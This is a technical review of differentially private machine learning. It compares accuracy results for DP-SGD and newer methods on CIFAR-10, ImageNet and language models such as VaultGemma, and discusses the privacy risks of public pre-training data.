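| 1 | 56.8% | 56.4% | 43.2% | more than 8.6 times |
| 2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 34.1% | more than 6.8 times |
| 3 | 69.2% | 70.7% | 29.3% | more than 5.8 times |
| 4 | 71.9% | 73.5% | 26.5% | more than 5.3 times |
| 6 | 77.0% | 78.8% | 21.2% | more than 4.2 times |
| 8 | 79.5% | 81.4% | 18.6% | more than 3.7 times |
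| No privacy | above 94% | above 95% | below 5% | 1 |

Training at ε = 1 produces 2.3 times as many errors as training at ε = 8, which makes the higher value attractive. Accuracy was still rising at ε = 8. It gained 2.6 percentage points between ε = 6 and ε = 8, so increasing ε to 10 would probably add another point or two, still leaving the network far from 95%.

The larger network is more accurate at every budget except ε = 1, where the two are nearly equal. At the strictest budgets, an older and simpler method is more accurate than both. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh reached 60.3% at ε = 1 and 67.2% at ε = 2 by passing the images through fixed, handcrafted filters and privately training only a small classifier on the output. De and colleagues think this works because such a classifier needs few updates. The 2019 study found something similar on CIFAR-100, where logistic regression beat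 a neural network when there was a lot of noise.

With the same techniques, accuracy is much lower on harder datasets (32.4% on ImageNet at ε = 8) and much higher after pre-training on public data (96.7% on CIFAR-10).

### Progress since 2022

Accuracy at ε = 8 has barely improved since 2022. Shortly after De and colleagues published their results, Helena Klause and colleagues combined the new techniques with an extra normalisation layer called ScaleNorm and reported 82.5%. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025), which surveys record claims, still listed that figure as the highest for training from scratch. In July 2026, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* still used De and colleagues' 81.4% as its benchmark for DP-SGD.

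Accuracy has improved more at ε = 1. Xinyu Tang and colleagues first train the network on images generated by random processes, which contain nobody's personal data. They then train the last layer on the private images, followed by the whole network. This gave 72.32% at ε = 1, over 15 points more than De and colleagues got at the same ε and close to what De and colleagues got at ε = 4. The network seems to learn general visual features from the random images that it would otherwise have to learn despite the noise added for privacy. The initial images need not closely resemble the private data, since Bao and Bindschaedler got 70.81% by starting with satellite photographs instead.

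Most work from 2025 and 2026 tries to make better use of each noisy step. *Sharpness-Aware Initialization* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses part of the privacy budget to find a flat region, where small random changes to the weights barely affect the error, and then runs ordinary DP-SGD from there. Flatness settles early in training and later gets worse, so the method stops optimising it once it settles. The flat region is harder to find under noise, so this first phase gets the larger share of the budget. For one small network on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy by more than six points at ε = 1, where most other improvements add less than three.

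In *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, Zhang and Xie (2026) reduce the number of weights that receive noise. A short private warm-up identifies the weights with the largest gradients, and the rest are then frozen. In their measurements, 10% of the weights accounted for 86.4% of the gradient's squared length. Training only those weights would reduce the length of the noise by a factor of about 3.2 and the length of the signal by 7%. In practice the gain is smaller, because the warm-up selects the weights from noisy gradients and uses some of the privacy budget.

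Other methods correlate the noise across training steps, so that later noise partly cancels earlier noise. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (Gu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) chooses the correlations using estimates of how sharply the error surface curves. At ε = 5, this raised a small network's accuracy from 54.6% with DP-SGD to 58.1%, compared with 73.0% without privacy. The curvature estimates come from unlabelled public images, so this is not strictly a result without outside data.

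Gu and colleagues also report that they could match the published accuracy of an earlier correlated-noise method only by tuning its settings on the test images, which they call a common practice in the field. A model tuned this way looks more accurate than it would be on new data.

Shanmugam and colleagues take advantage of the gradient's structure. In one layer, the gradient lay almost entirely in about six directions before noise was added and was spread over nearly 500 afterwards. Their method replaces each noisy gradient matrix with the nearest matrix that has equal strength in every direction. This preserves the leading directions if they are still recognisable, but mostly amplifies noise if they are not. The replacement is post-processing, so it uses no extra privacy budget.

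With batches of 4,096 at ε = 4, the method raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 39.3% to 48.7%, and adding a filter that smooths gradients over time gave 50.3%. The filter alone, with batches of 256, gave 49.0%, which is within the normal variation of the combined result. A wider network, Wide-ResNet-16-4, reached 56.2%. These gains are large, but the baseline was weak. De and colleagues had reached 71.9% with the same network and privacy budget, so their training techniques mattered far more than the new optimiser.

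On CIFAR-100, the method beat DP-SGD only at a batch size of 8,192, where DP-SGD's accuracy had already fallen sharply. When each method used its best batch size, plain DP-SGD was more accurate, at 29.3% compared with 26.5%. Shanmugam and colleagues did not test their optimiser with the full set of techniques from 2022, so it may yet improve the best results.

### Which techniques hold up

The published gains are hard to compare because they come from different networks, datasets and programs. Bao and Bindschaedler therefore tested 11 private training techniques whose inventors had claimed record results. Under the original conditions, their results were consistent with all 11 papers. When they changed the dataset, network or budget, they found that only seven techniques gave the promised improvement. They ran most of the from-scratch comparisons on a Wide-ResNet-16-4 at ε = 8, with three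 runs each.

One study trained the same network 500 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed, which determines the random choices in a run. At ε = 8, accuracy ranged from 64.1% to 68.6%, a spread of 4.5 points, compared with 3.6 without privacy. A single lucky run can therefore look like progress. The study also simulated false improvements using a pre-trained model at ε = 8. Each trial treated the best three of ten runs as a new method and compared them with three random runs of the same method. A common rule of thumb counts a result as an improvement if the two averages differ by more than the sum of their standard deviations. Under that rule, 357 of 1,000 trials showed a false improvement. With a paired t-test, a standard statistical test, 153 did.

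Choosing a favourable seed is also a privacy problem. The seed determines the noise, so an attacker who can work out the seed can calculate the noise and remove it.

These techniques passed:

- **Large batches with more noise.** Bao and Bindschaedler found them so reliable that they made them the default for the other tests.
- **The techniques of De and colleagues.** Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 77.8%, slightly below the 78.7% that De and colleagues reported for this network with the same batch size. The benefit shrank with the budget, from 6.1 points at ε = 8 to 3.3 at ε = 1 and 0.2 at ε = 0.1.
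- **Mixing altered versions of the same image.** This extension of the previous method reached 78.5%, or 79.8% with a different order of layers. Bao and Bindschaedler had helped to develop it themselves.
- **Reordering the layers.** Moving the normalisation and activation layers helped at every budget. At ε = 8 it added 2.4 points over the baseline and 8.3 over the worst order.
- **Handcrafted filters.** They beat the techniques of De and colleagues at ε = 1 and 2, drew level at 4 and fell six points behind at 8.
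- **Starting from random-process images.** The repeat runs averaged 72.5% at ε = 1.
- **Fine-tuning a small, selected share of a pre-trained model's weights.** This was a generous pass. The improvement in the statistical comparison was not significant, and on three new datasets it did much worse than training only the last layer.

ScaleNorm was among the four that failed. It raised the basic network's accuracy by about one point but lowered accuracy after the layers were reordered, and it made no clear difference when combined with the techniques of De and colleagues. Klause and colleagues had reported a single run and not released their code. Their 82.5% may be correct, but the extra 1.1 points are poor evidence that ScaleNorm is better.

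Two of the other failures were new clipping methods, "mixed ghost clipping" and "automatic clipping". The original evaluation of mixed ghost clipping used only large pre-trained models and did not separate the method's effect from that of the models. In the repeat tests, it made no significant difference on one such model and was 2.3 points worse than ordinary clipping on another. Automatic clipping makes tuning easier by removing the need to choose C, but it gave the same accuracy as the original method. The fourth failure was a method that fine-tunes only the first and last layers of a pre-trained model. Its original evaluation used single runs on one type of network. On a different type, it was generally no better than training the last layer alone.

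The successful techniques often overlap, so their gains cannot just be added. Reordering the layers raised accuracy by 2.4 points on its own but by only 0.3 on top of the methods of De and colleagues. Those methods are also slow, with a pass over the data taking about 94 times as long as in ordinary training and 11 times as long as in basic DP-SGD.

The study makes the central result of 2022 more credible, though it repeated the experiment on the smaller network and did not test the 81.4% figure directly. It also shows that the improvements depend on a large privacy budget. Researchers developed many of these methods at ε = 8, and a hospital or bank that needs ε = 1 should expect smaller improvements.

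### Why 88% at ε = 4 is not a new record

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* reports 88.17% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4 and 82.96% at ε = 1, both higher than the best DP-SGD result at ε = 8. But the comparison is unequal because the method leaves the labels public.

DP-SGD adds noise to millions of gradient coordinates, while the newer method adds it to the network's output, which for CIFAR-10 is a list of ten class probabilities. At each step, the program replaces this list with a random one that tends to resemble it, then calculates the error against the true label. Learning is easier because fewer values are noisy and the labels are exact.

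Public labels make sense in some cases, such as when a lender's risk categories are already known. The paper also gives the example of chest X-rays whose diagnoses appear in public registries. In most medical datasets, though, the diagnosis is among the facts patients most want to keep private.

The privacy proof also seems to have a serious gap. It treats the gradient calculation as post-processing, on the grounds that this step uses only the noisy probabilities. But the gradient of a weight also depends on the values that the original image produces inside the network, so the calculation uses the private data again and is not post-processing. For example, in a one-layer network trained on a single image, the first update to each class's weights is the image itself multiplied by a random number. Anyone who sees that update can recover the picture up to its brightness and contrast. Unless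 the proof can be repaired, the stated ε may not hold even for the images, and the 88.17% cannot count as accuracy at ε = 4.

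## ImageNet and language models trained privately from scratch

ImageNet is a much harder test of private training than CIFAR-10. It has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. The highest accuracy at ε = 8 without outside data is 39.2%, compared with about 75% for a similar network trained without privacy. That result is from 2022, and several newer optimisers have not matched it. The best-known private language model is Google's VaultGemma, trained with a privacy budget of ε = 2. It performs about as well as non-private models from several years earlier.

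### The first attempts

Simply replacing SGD with DP-SGD on ImageNet gave very low accuracy. Kurakin, Song and colleagues (2022) tested this at Google with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, in *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*. Their most quoted result is 6.9% accuracy at ε = 13.2 after ten passes over the data, but the same network reached 20.6% at ε = 10 with larger batches and 70 passes. Later papers use the lower figure for comparison, which makes the progress during 2022 look larger than it was.

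Noise caused nearly all of the loss in accuracy. After ten passes over the data, ResNet-18 scored 58.7% with ordinary training and 56.4% with clipping and a negligible amount of noise, so clipping lowered accuracy by only about two points. Accuracy was 11.3% at ε = 71 and 45.7% even at an ε of about ten million. Raising ε from 8 to 10 would therefore have improved accuracy very little.

A few months later, De and colleagues reached 32.4% top-1 and 55.8% top-5 accuracy at ε = 8, using the techniques they had developed on CIFAR-10. They used batches of 16,384 and four altered versions of each image. Because each run took so much compute, they tried only a few settings with a single seed.

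Their network was NF-ResNet-50, a 50-layer design from *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets* (Brock, De and Smith, 2021). It rescales the signal by fixed amounts and standardises the weights, so it does not need batch normalisation, which cannot be used with DP-SGD. According to De and colleagues, it matches an ordinary ResNet-50 when both are trained without privacy. Kurakin and colleagues measured 75.3% for ResNet-50 after 90 passes through the training data without privacy, so the gap between private and non-private accuracy in 2022 was about 43 points.

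### The total amount of noise

Six months later, Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, raised accuracy to 39.2% with the same network and privacy budget. They used a simple approximation for ε to tune DP-SGD with little compute.

Consider a network with one weight, where every clipped gradient has length C. A training example enters a batch of size B with probability q = B/N, and shifts the averaged gradient by C/B when it does. Over T steps its expected contribution is TC/N. Each step also adds noise with standard deviation σC/B. The noise draws are independent, so their sum has a standard deviation of √T · σC/B. Dividing the contribution by the noise gives q√T/σ. Sander and colleagues divide this by a further √2 to get a signal-to-noise ratio r, and call its inverse the total amount of noise. The budget is then approximately

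$$\varepsilon\;\approx\; r^2+2r\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)},\qquad r=\frac{q\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}.$$

When r is small, the first term hardly matters and the formula becomes the 2016 theorem of Abadi and colleagues, with √2 in place of the unknown constant. For the ImageNet runs, the formula gives an ε of 8.26, while a full privacy accountant gives 8.00. Sander and colleagues use the formula for quick planning and the accountant for the budgets they report.

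The approximation works only when the noise multiplier σ is above about 2. Below that, ε rises steeply as σ falls, which Sander and colleagues call a "privacy wall". This is probably because, when the noise is weak, a single batch containing a training example can reveal its presence, so leaving the example out of most batches no longer helps much.

This explains much of the benefit of large batches. If a developer doubles both the batch size and σ, the noise in the averaged gradient stays the same and the network learns about as well as before, but ε drops sharply as long as σ is below 2. Kurakin and colleagues had already seen this effect when they increased the batch size from 1,024 to 65,536 and raised the noise in proportion, keeping the number of steps fixed. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%, while ε fell from 980 million to 67,000. Once σ passes about 4, increasing both further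 adds almost no privacy and only slows training.

The formula also shows that doubling the dataset roughly halves ε if the batch size, noise and number of steps stay fixed, because r is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. Sander and colleagues tested this by training on parts of CIFAR-10. The network scored 59.9% at ε = 150 with 5,000 images, and 74.0% at ε = 7.1 with all 50,000. On ImageNet, using the whole dataset instead of half reduced ε from about 18 to 8 and added 1.3 points of accuracy. Small organisations have less data to learn from and therefore also need more noise for the same privacy budget.

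### Tuning with small batches

Sander and colleagues needed four days on 32 A100 graphics processors to reproduce the 32.4% run, compared with a few hours for ordinary training on the same hardware. Runs that long made it infeasible to search through dozens of settings.

They instead shrank the batch from 16,384 to 128 and reduced σ by the same factor, from 2.5 to about 0.02. Each step then has the same noise in its averaged gradient as in the full run, but needs only 1/128 as many gradient calculations. A test run took less than a day on one processor. The best settings were the same at batch sizes of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly and linearly with the logarithm of the batch size, so they could predict the result of the full run.

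The search favoured a higher learning rate, no momentum, a shorter running average of the weights and eight mildly altered versions of each image. Sander and colleagues got only 30.2% accuracy when they repeated the 2022 recipe, and these changes together raised it to 36.1%. They then used the formula to trade steps for batch size. Cutting the steps from 72,000 to 18,000 and doubling the batch to 32,768 left ε unchanged and raised accuracy to 39.2%. The low-compute simulation had predicted a gain of 1.3 points from this last change, less than half the actual 3.1. It was more useful for choosing between settings than for estimating how much they would help.

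They used the same method to compare network designs. Vision transformers, which do very well in ordinary training, gave the worst results. They have fewer built-in assumptions about images and need more steps to learn them, but private training limits the number of steps.

The method has a serious drawback for anyone with sensitive data, because a test run with σ = 0.02 has practically no privacy guarantee. For comparison, Kurakin and colleagues calculated an ε of about ten million for a run with σ = 0.028. Only the final model is meant for release, and the chosen settings probably reveal little about any one person, but the reported ε = 8 does not cover the search for those settings. Sander and colleagues suggest tuning on a similar public dataset where possible. They acknowledge that their method cannot be used on the private data if non-private training is not allowed.

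### Competing records

In *DiSK*, Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2024) reported a new record ImageNet accuracy of 36.89% at ε = 8, although a result of 39.2% had been public for two years. They compared their ImageNet result only with that of De and colleagues. Rerunning that recipe with an improved accountant raised its accuracy to 33.56%, and their method added another 3.3 points.

DiSK treats each noisy gradient as an imperfect measurement of the true gradient, which it estimates with a simplified Kalman filter, a control engineering technique for tracking a moving object from unreliable readings. At each step, it predicts how the gradient has changed since the last update and combines this prediction with the new measurement. DiSK requires at most twice the computation and memory of DP-SGD.

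The gain over the rerun baseline is believable, but two details complicate the comparison. Zhang and colleagues describe the network as a small vision transformer in one place and as ResNet-50 in another. They also report 40% accuracy on validation images, but in the original recipe those images come from a part of the training set reserved for tuning, so the figure to compare with 39.2% is their test accuracy of 36.89%. Their δ was about four times smaller than in the other studies, which makes the guarantee slightly stricter, but the difference is too small to explain the shortfall.

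*DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) came closer, at 38.1%, and correctly reported its result as just below that of Sander and colleagues. Its optimiser is a private version of Adam, the usual choice in non-private deep learning. Adam gives each weight its own step size based on that weight's past gradients. Noise distorts those step sizes, and private Adam often does worse than DP-SGD. At each step, DP-MicroAdam updates only the weights with the largest gradients, around 1% of them in the non-private original, and stores the remaining gradients for later. Real signals build up in the stored gradients, while noise tends to cancel out.

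The result came from Wide-ResNet-16-4, a much smaller network, with Adam's default settings. Training took 8.5 days on eight H100 processors, or 68 processor-days, compared with 128 for the 2022 recipe on older A100s. Hudişteanu and colleagues argue that the 39.2% result relied on extensive tuning and a larger network. Their method is therefore attractive to developers who cannot tune extensively, but Sander and colleagues still hold the record.

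| Source | Network | ε | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, 10 passes | ResNet-18 | 13.2 | 6.9% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, 70 passes | ResNet-18 | 10 | 20.6% |
| De and colleagues | NF-ResNet-50 | 8 | 32.4% |
| Sander and colleagues | NF-ResNet-50 | 8 | 39.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50 or vision transformer | 8 | 36.89% |
| Hudişteanu and colleagues | Wide-ResNet-16-4 | 8 | 38.1% |
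| Non-private, Kurakin and colleagues | ResNet-18 | none | 70.8% |
| Non-private, Kurakin and colleagues | ResNet-50 | none | 75.3% |

The 39.2% model is 36 points less accurate than the non-private ResNet-50 and makes about 2.5 times as many errors. On CIFAR-10, De and colleagues' best network was less than 15 points behind its non-private counterpart. ImageNet has 25 times as many training images, which reduces the noise needed, but it has 100 times as many classes.

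### How much the recipe matters

In August 2026, Shanmugam and colleagues compared three optimisers on ImageNet under identical conditions. They trained NF-ResNet-50 for 120 passes over the data, with batches of 32,768 and four altered versions of each image, and averaged the results over three seeds. Their method, DP-Muon, equalises the strength of the noisy gradient in every direction.

| Optimiser | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
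|---|---|---|
| DP-AdamW | 10.37% | 18.64% |
| DP-SGD | 18.47% | 24.60% |
| DP-Muon | 20.97% | 27.32% |

DP-Muon beat DP-SGD at both privacy budgets, and its results varied less between seeds. This direct comparison is better evidence for an optimiser than a comparison with figures from another paper. Both methods did about six points worse at ε = 4 than at the customary ε = 8.

The DP-SGD baseline, however, is very low. Sander and colleagues got 39.2% from plain DP-SGD with the same network, batch size and ε. That is 14.6 points above the baseline, a difference over five times the gain from DP-Muon. They also trained for longer, taking 18,000 steps (about 460 passes over the data) compared with about 4,700 steps (120 passes) here. In their small-batch simulations, cutting the number of steps from 72,000 to 9,000 lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, even with ε held constant. Differences in the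 learning rate, the altered images and weight averaging may account for the rest.

At ε = 8, the 2022 recipe scored 32.4% in the original paper, 30.2% when Sander and colleagues repeated it, and 33.56% with the newer accountant. That range is about as wide as the improvement from DiSK. A new optimiser that adds three points to a weak baseline may add less to a well-tuned one, and in these comparisons neither DiSK nor DP-Muon has a published ImageNet result combined with the 39.2% recipe.

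### VaultGemma

Language models have an advantage over image classifiers because far more training data is available for them. The total-noise formula implies that a very large dataset can support a small ε with tolerable noise, provided the batches are also very large. *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (2021), by Rohan Anil and colleagues at Google, showed this with BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words. With batches of about two million examples, the private version guessed 60.5% of the hidden words correctly at ε = 5.36, compared with about 70% for non-private versions.

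In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. Google described it at the time as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its privacy budget is ε = 2 (with δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰), well below the ε = 8 customary for image classifiers. The factor e^ε is about 7.4 at ε = 2, compared with 2,981 at ε = 8.

The two budgets cover different units of data, though. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Google split longer documents into several sequences and packed shorter ones together. For a document that fills four sequences, the guarantee weakens to ε = 8, with a larger δ. A person whose details appear on hundreds of web pages gets no meaningful guarantee for all of them together.

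Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. The last column gives the score from random guessing.

| Benchmark | What it tests | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1% | 62.3% | 25% |
| PIQA | everyday physical reasoning | 68.0% | 73.8% | 50% |
| SocialIQA | social situations | 46.2% | 48.9% | 33% |
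| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 62.0% | 63.2% | 50% |
| ARC-Easy | easier school science questions | 51.8% | 73.0% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science questions | 26.5% | 38.4% | 25% |
| TriviaQA | factual recall | 11.2% | 39.8% | near 0% |

The close scores on BoolQ are not encouraging, since always answering "yes" scores about 62%. VaultGemma is barely above chance on the harder science questions. Its largest relative loss is in factual recall, as expected from the privacy guarantee. A fact that appears in only one sequence should have very little effect on a private model, though the model can learn facts that appear in many.

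The comparison with Gemma 3 does not isolate the effect of private training, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and was trained partly to imitate a larger model. Google also compared VaultGemma with GPT-2, a model of similar size from 2019, and concluded that private training now produces models roughly as good as non-private models from five years earlier.

### Scaling laws for private language models

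Google planned VaultGemma using *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), by Ryan McKenna, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts how well a larger model will perform. Non-private laws mainly relate a model's error to its size and the amount of training data, while private ones must also account for the noise added for privacy.

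McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models of many sizes and predicted their error from the number of parameters, the number of steps and the ratio of the noise to the batch size. Sander and colleagues held the same ratio constant in their ImageNet search, and it is useful here for the same reason. One set of training runs can cover many combinations of ε and dataset size, because a privacy accountant can later calculate which combinations give each ratio.

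Differential privacy considerably changes the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation among model size, batch size and number of steps. Developers training privately do better with a much smaller model and much larger batches than they would use without privacy. Models across a range of sizes perform similarly if the developer adjusts the batch size and number of steps to match.

Raising ε alone brings diminishing returns. A larger ε permits less noise, but the developer also needs more computation or data to take full advantage of it. Conversely, an organisation with plenty of text and processors can reach a given quality at a smaller ε. This is how VaultGemma could use an ε of 2, but few hospitals or banks training on their own records would have that option.

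## Public pre-training followed by private fine-tuning

An organisation with too few records to train a good private model from scratch can privately fine-tune a model pre-trained on public data. This approach has raised the accuracy of private image classifiers more than any other. De and colleagues used it to reach 86.7% on ImageNet at ε = 8, compared with 39.2% for the leading network trained from scratch at the same budget. They also reached 83.8% at ε = 0.5, which suggests that a budget of 8 is often unnecessary when a good public model exists. Critics question whether the public data are free of privacy concerns and how much of the accuracy comes from the private data.

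### How the two stages work

A developer first pre-trains a network without clipping or noise on data treated as non-sensitive, then fine-tunes it with DP-SGD on sensitive data. The stated ε and δ cover only the sensitive data, so the finished model may reveal examples from the pre-training data.

A pre-trained image classifier turns a photograph into useful features, such as textures and the shapes of common objects. For a new task it may need only a new last layer, which combines those features into a score for each class. Training fewer weights reduces the noise, because the noise's length grows with the square root of the number of weights trained. In a standard ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes, the last layer holds about half a million of the 11.7 million weights. Training only that layer cuts the noise's length to just over a fifth at the same noise multiplier and batch size.

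The weights also start close to a good solution, so they need fewer and smaller changes, and a shorter run needs less noise per step. The best ImageNet run by De and colleagues took 1,000 steps, while the 39.2% run from scratch took 18,000.

Freezing the earlier layers also makes huge batches practical, because the program can compute each image's features once, store them and reuse them at every step, as long as it does not randomly alter the images. De and colleagues used batches of 262,144 images, about a fifth of the ImageNet training set. One of these runs had a noise multiplier of 9.1, compared with 2.5 in their run from scratch. But the noise was divided by a batch size 16 times as large, so each coordinate of the averaged gradient had less than a quarter as much noise.

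### From 48% to 87% on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues tried this on ImageNet in early 2022, at ε = 10. They trained a ResNet-18 without privacy on Places365, a set of 1.8 million photographs of scenes. They then replaced its last layer with a randomly initialised one for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned the network with DP-SGD. After 70 passes through the data, accuracy reached 37.7% when they trained every layer, compared with 20.6% from scratch. Freezing three of the network's four main groups of layers raised accuracy to 40.7%, but freezing all four lowered it to 36.9%, probably because features learned from landscapes and buildings are not enough to recognise animals. Increasing the batch size to 65,536 gave the best result, 47.9%.

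Their abstract compares this with 75% for the same network without privacy, but that figure matches the larger ResNet-50. ResNet-18 reached 70.8%, so the gap is about 23 points instead of 27, which is still very large.

De and colleagues nearly closed the gap a few months later, with larger networks and far more pre-training data. For ImageNet and Places-365 they used JFT-300M and JFT-4B, two internal Google collections of 300 million and 4 billion labelled images. The table shows their results at ε = 8, except for the from-scratch figures for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which come from other researchers.

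| Private dataset | Pre-training data | From scratch, ε = 8 | Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | Same network fine-tuned without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 96.7% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 42.0% | 81.8% | – |
| Places-365 | JFT-300M | – | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 39.2% | 86.7% | 88.5% |

On ImageNet, the private network makes about 16% more errors than the non-private one. De and colleagues trained the non-private network with momentum and strong regularisation, so the comparison is fair to it.

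In the Places-365 experiment, the remaining loss came mainly from the layers before the last, which the noise kept from adapting as well as they otherwise would. When De and colleagues trained only the last layer, accuracy was 54.4% with privacy and 54.5% without it. Training all the layers added 2.5 points without privacy but only 0.7 with it.

Stronger pre-trained models always gave better private results. With the same settings and only the last layer trained, a 50-layer network reached 75.4% on ImageNet and a 200-layer network reached 79.9%. When Kurakin and colleagues trained from scratch, however, their smaller network did better at low privacy budgets. A larger pre-trained network provides better features, and if only its last layer is trained, most of its extra weights receive no noise.

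De and colleagues removed exact and near duplicates of ImageNet images from the pre-training data, because otherwise the network could have been trained on the "private" images without privacy protection. In an earlier version, they mistakenly checked JFT-300M only against the test images. Several results improved after they corrected this, so the high accuracy does not seem to depend on duplicates.

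### Whether fine-tuning needs a budget of 8

De and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of their best ImageNet network at six privacy budgets. The third column gives the factor e^ε from the formal guarantee.

| ε | Accuracy | e^ε | Errors relative to non-private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.6% | 1.1 | 1.95 times |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 1.6 | 1.41 times |
| 1 | 84.4% | 2.7 | 1.36 times |
| 2 | 85.6% | 7.4 | 1.25 times |
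| 4 | 86.0% | 55 | 1.22 times |
| 8 | 86.7% | 2,981 | 1.16 times |
| No privacy | 88.5% | no limit | 1 |

Raising ε from 0.5 to 8 adds 2.9 points of accuracy but gives up almost all of the formal guarantee. Erlingsson and colleagues' bound limits an attacker's advantage in membership inference to about 0.39 at ε = 0.5, but the limit rises to almost 1 at ε = 8. Even at ε = 0.1, the network is more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without differential privacy.

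Harsh Mehta and colleagues, who also pre-trained on JFT-4B, saw the same pattern, reaching 81.1% at ε = 1 and 81.7% at ε = 4. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) raised the ImageNet figure at ε = 8 to 88.5% and reached 86.8% at ε = 1, slightly above the 2022 result at ε = 8.

The budget mattered more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 81.8% at ε = 8 to 70.3% at ε = 1. Training all the layers was about four points more accurate than training only the last layer at ε = 8, but three points less accurate at ε = 1. A better public model can make up for the accuracy lost at the smaller budget. Zhiqi Bu and colleagues reached 83.0% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 1 in 2022, using a large vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet.

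The custom of reporting results at ε = 8 is hard to justify for tasks that a public model already handles well. The very small budgets need some caution, though, because they omit the privacy loss from hyperparameter tuning. That loss could be large relative to ε = 0.5, even if it would hardly matter relative to ε = 8.

### Newer results on images and text

Hudişteanu and colleagues (2025) report some of the strongest recent results for image fine-tuning at ε = 8. They used their private optimiser to fine-tune DeiT-Base, a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. It reached 97.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.53% without privacy, and 83.63% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.53%. Privacy nearly doubled the errors on CIFAR-10 and increased them by about 73% on CIFAR-100. The smallest version of the network lost much more accuracy on CIFAR-100, falling from 84.86% to 71.70%.

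These figures are only slightly better than those from 2022. The CIFAR-100 result at ε = 8 is less than a percentage point above what Bu and colleagues reached at ε = 1 with a larger model. The optimiser seems to help, since two other methods for fine-tuning DeiT-Base reached 80.40% and 78.51%, but the choice of starting model probably matters more.

Language models are natural candidates for the same approach because knowledge of grammar and vocabulary is useful for almost any text. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a survey of the field, reports "only modest drops in utility" when researchers privately fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Kurakin and colleagues noted that larger language models did better in such experiments, and suggested that fine-tuning changes them along relatively few directions, so most of the noise does little harm.

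Dong (2026) is less optimistic about larger models, writing in *DP-SelFT* that the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning "remains substantial", even with methods that train only a small number of added weights. Dong's method generates private synthetic text and uses it to choose which of the model's weights to train. Because the text is already private, the method can reuse it for this choice without increasing ε.

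*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares in more detail two Google models fine-tuned at several privacy budgets. Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion parameters, was pre-trained normally, while VaultGemma was pre-trained with differential privacy. The scores below range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Task | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
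| Gemma-2-2B | First | 0.926 | 0.874 | 0.871 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Second | 0.872 | 0.796 | 0.789 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Third | 0.995 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fourth | 0.977 | 0.869 | 0.848 |
| VaultGemma | First | 0.907 | 0.839 | 0.825 |
| VaultGemma | Second | 0.599 | 0.377 | 0.363 |
| VaultGemma | Third | 0.974 | 0.866 | 0.852 |
| VaultGemma | Fourth | 0.922 | 0.628 | 0.595 |

At ε = 8, Gemma's scores fell by 0.03 to 0.11, and the drop on the fourth task was too large to call "modest". Tightening the budget to ε = 3 lowered the scores by only another 0.003 to 0.021. As on ImageNet, a developer who accepts the loss at ε = 8 gives up little more by choosing a much stronger guarantee.

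VaultGemma lost more on every task, and nearly 0.3 on the fourth. It is half the size of Gemma-2-2B and was a weaker model to start with, so these figures do not isolate the effect of private pre-training. They are consistent with the results in image classification, where weaker starting models lost more accuracy from the noise.

Private fine-tuning also needs a lot of data and computation. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses privacy budgets of 8 and 16, batches of 4,096 sequences and about 24 hours on an A100 processor for each model. An organisation with only a few hundred documents could not form batches that large.

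### The people in the public data

Tramèr and colleagues object most strongly to calling these models private. Many publicly accessible web pages contain personal details that someone posted for a narrow purpose, by mistake, or without the knowledge of the person they describe. A network can memorise those details during pre-training, and private fine-tuning does not remove them.

"Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining" imagines a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1, a very strict privacy budget, and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. When a user called Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his phone number, the model fills in the correct number. The company can truthfully reply that the guarantee covered only the chat messages, and that he had once put his number in a public document. The company is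 fictional, but Peter W. is a real person and GPT-2 did memorise his number. GPT-2 was also trained on a transcript of a private online conversation whose participants probably didn't know it had been published.

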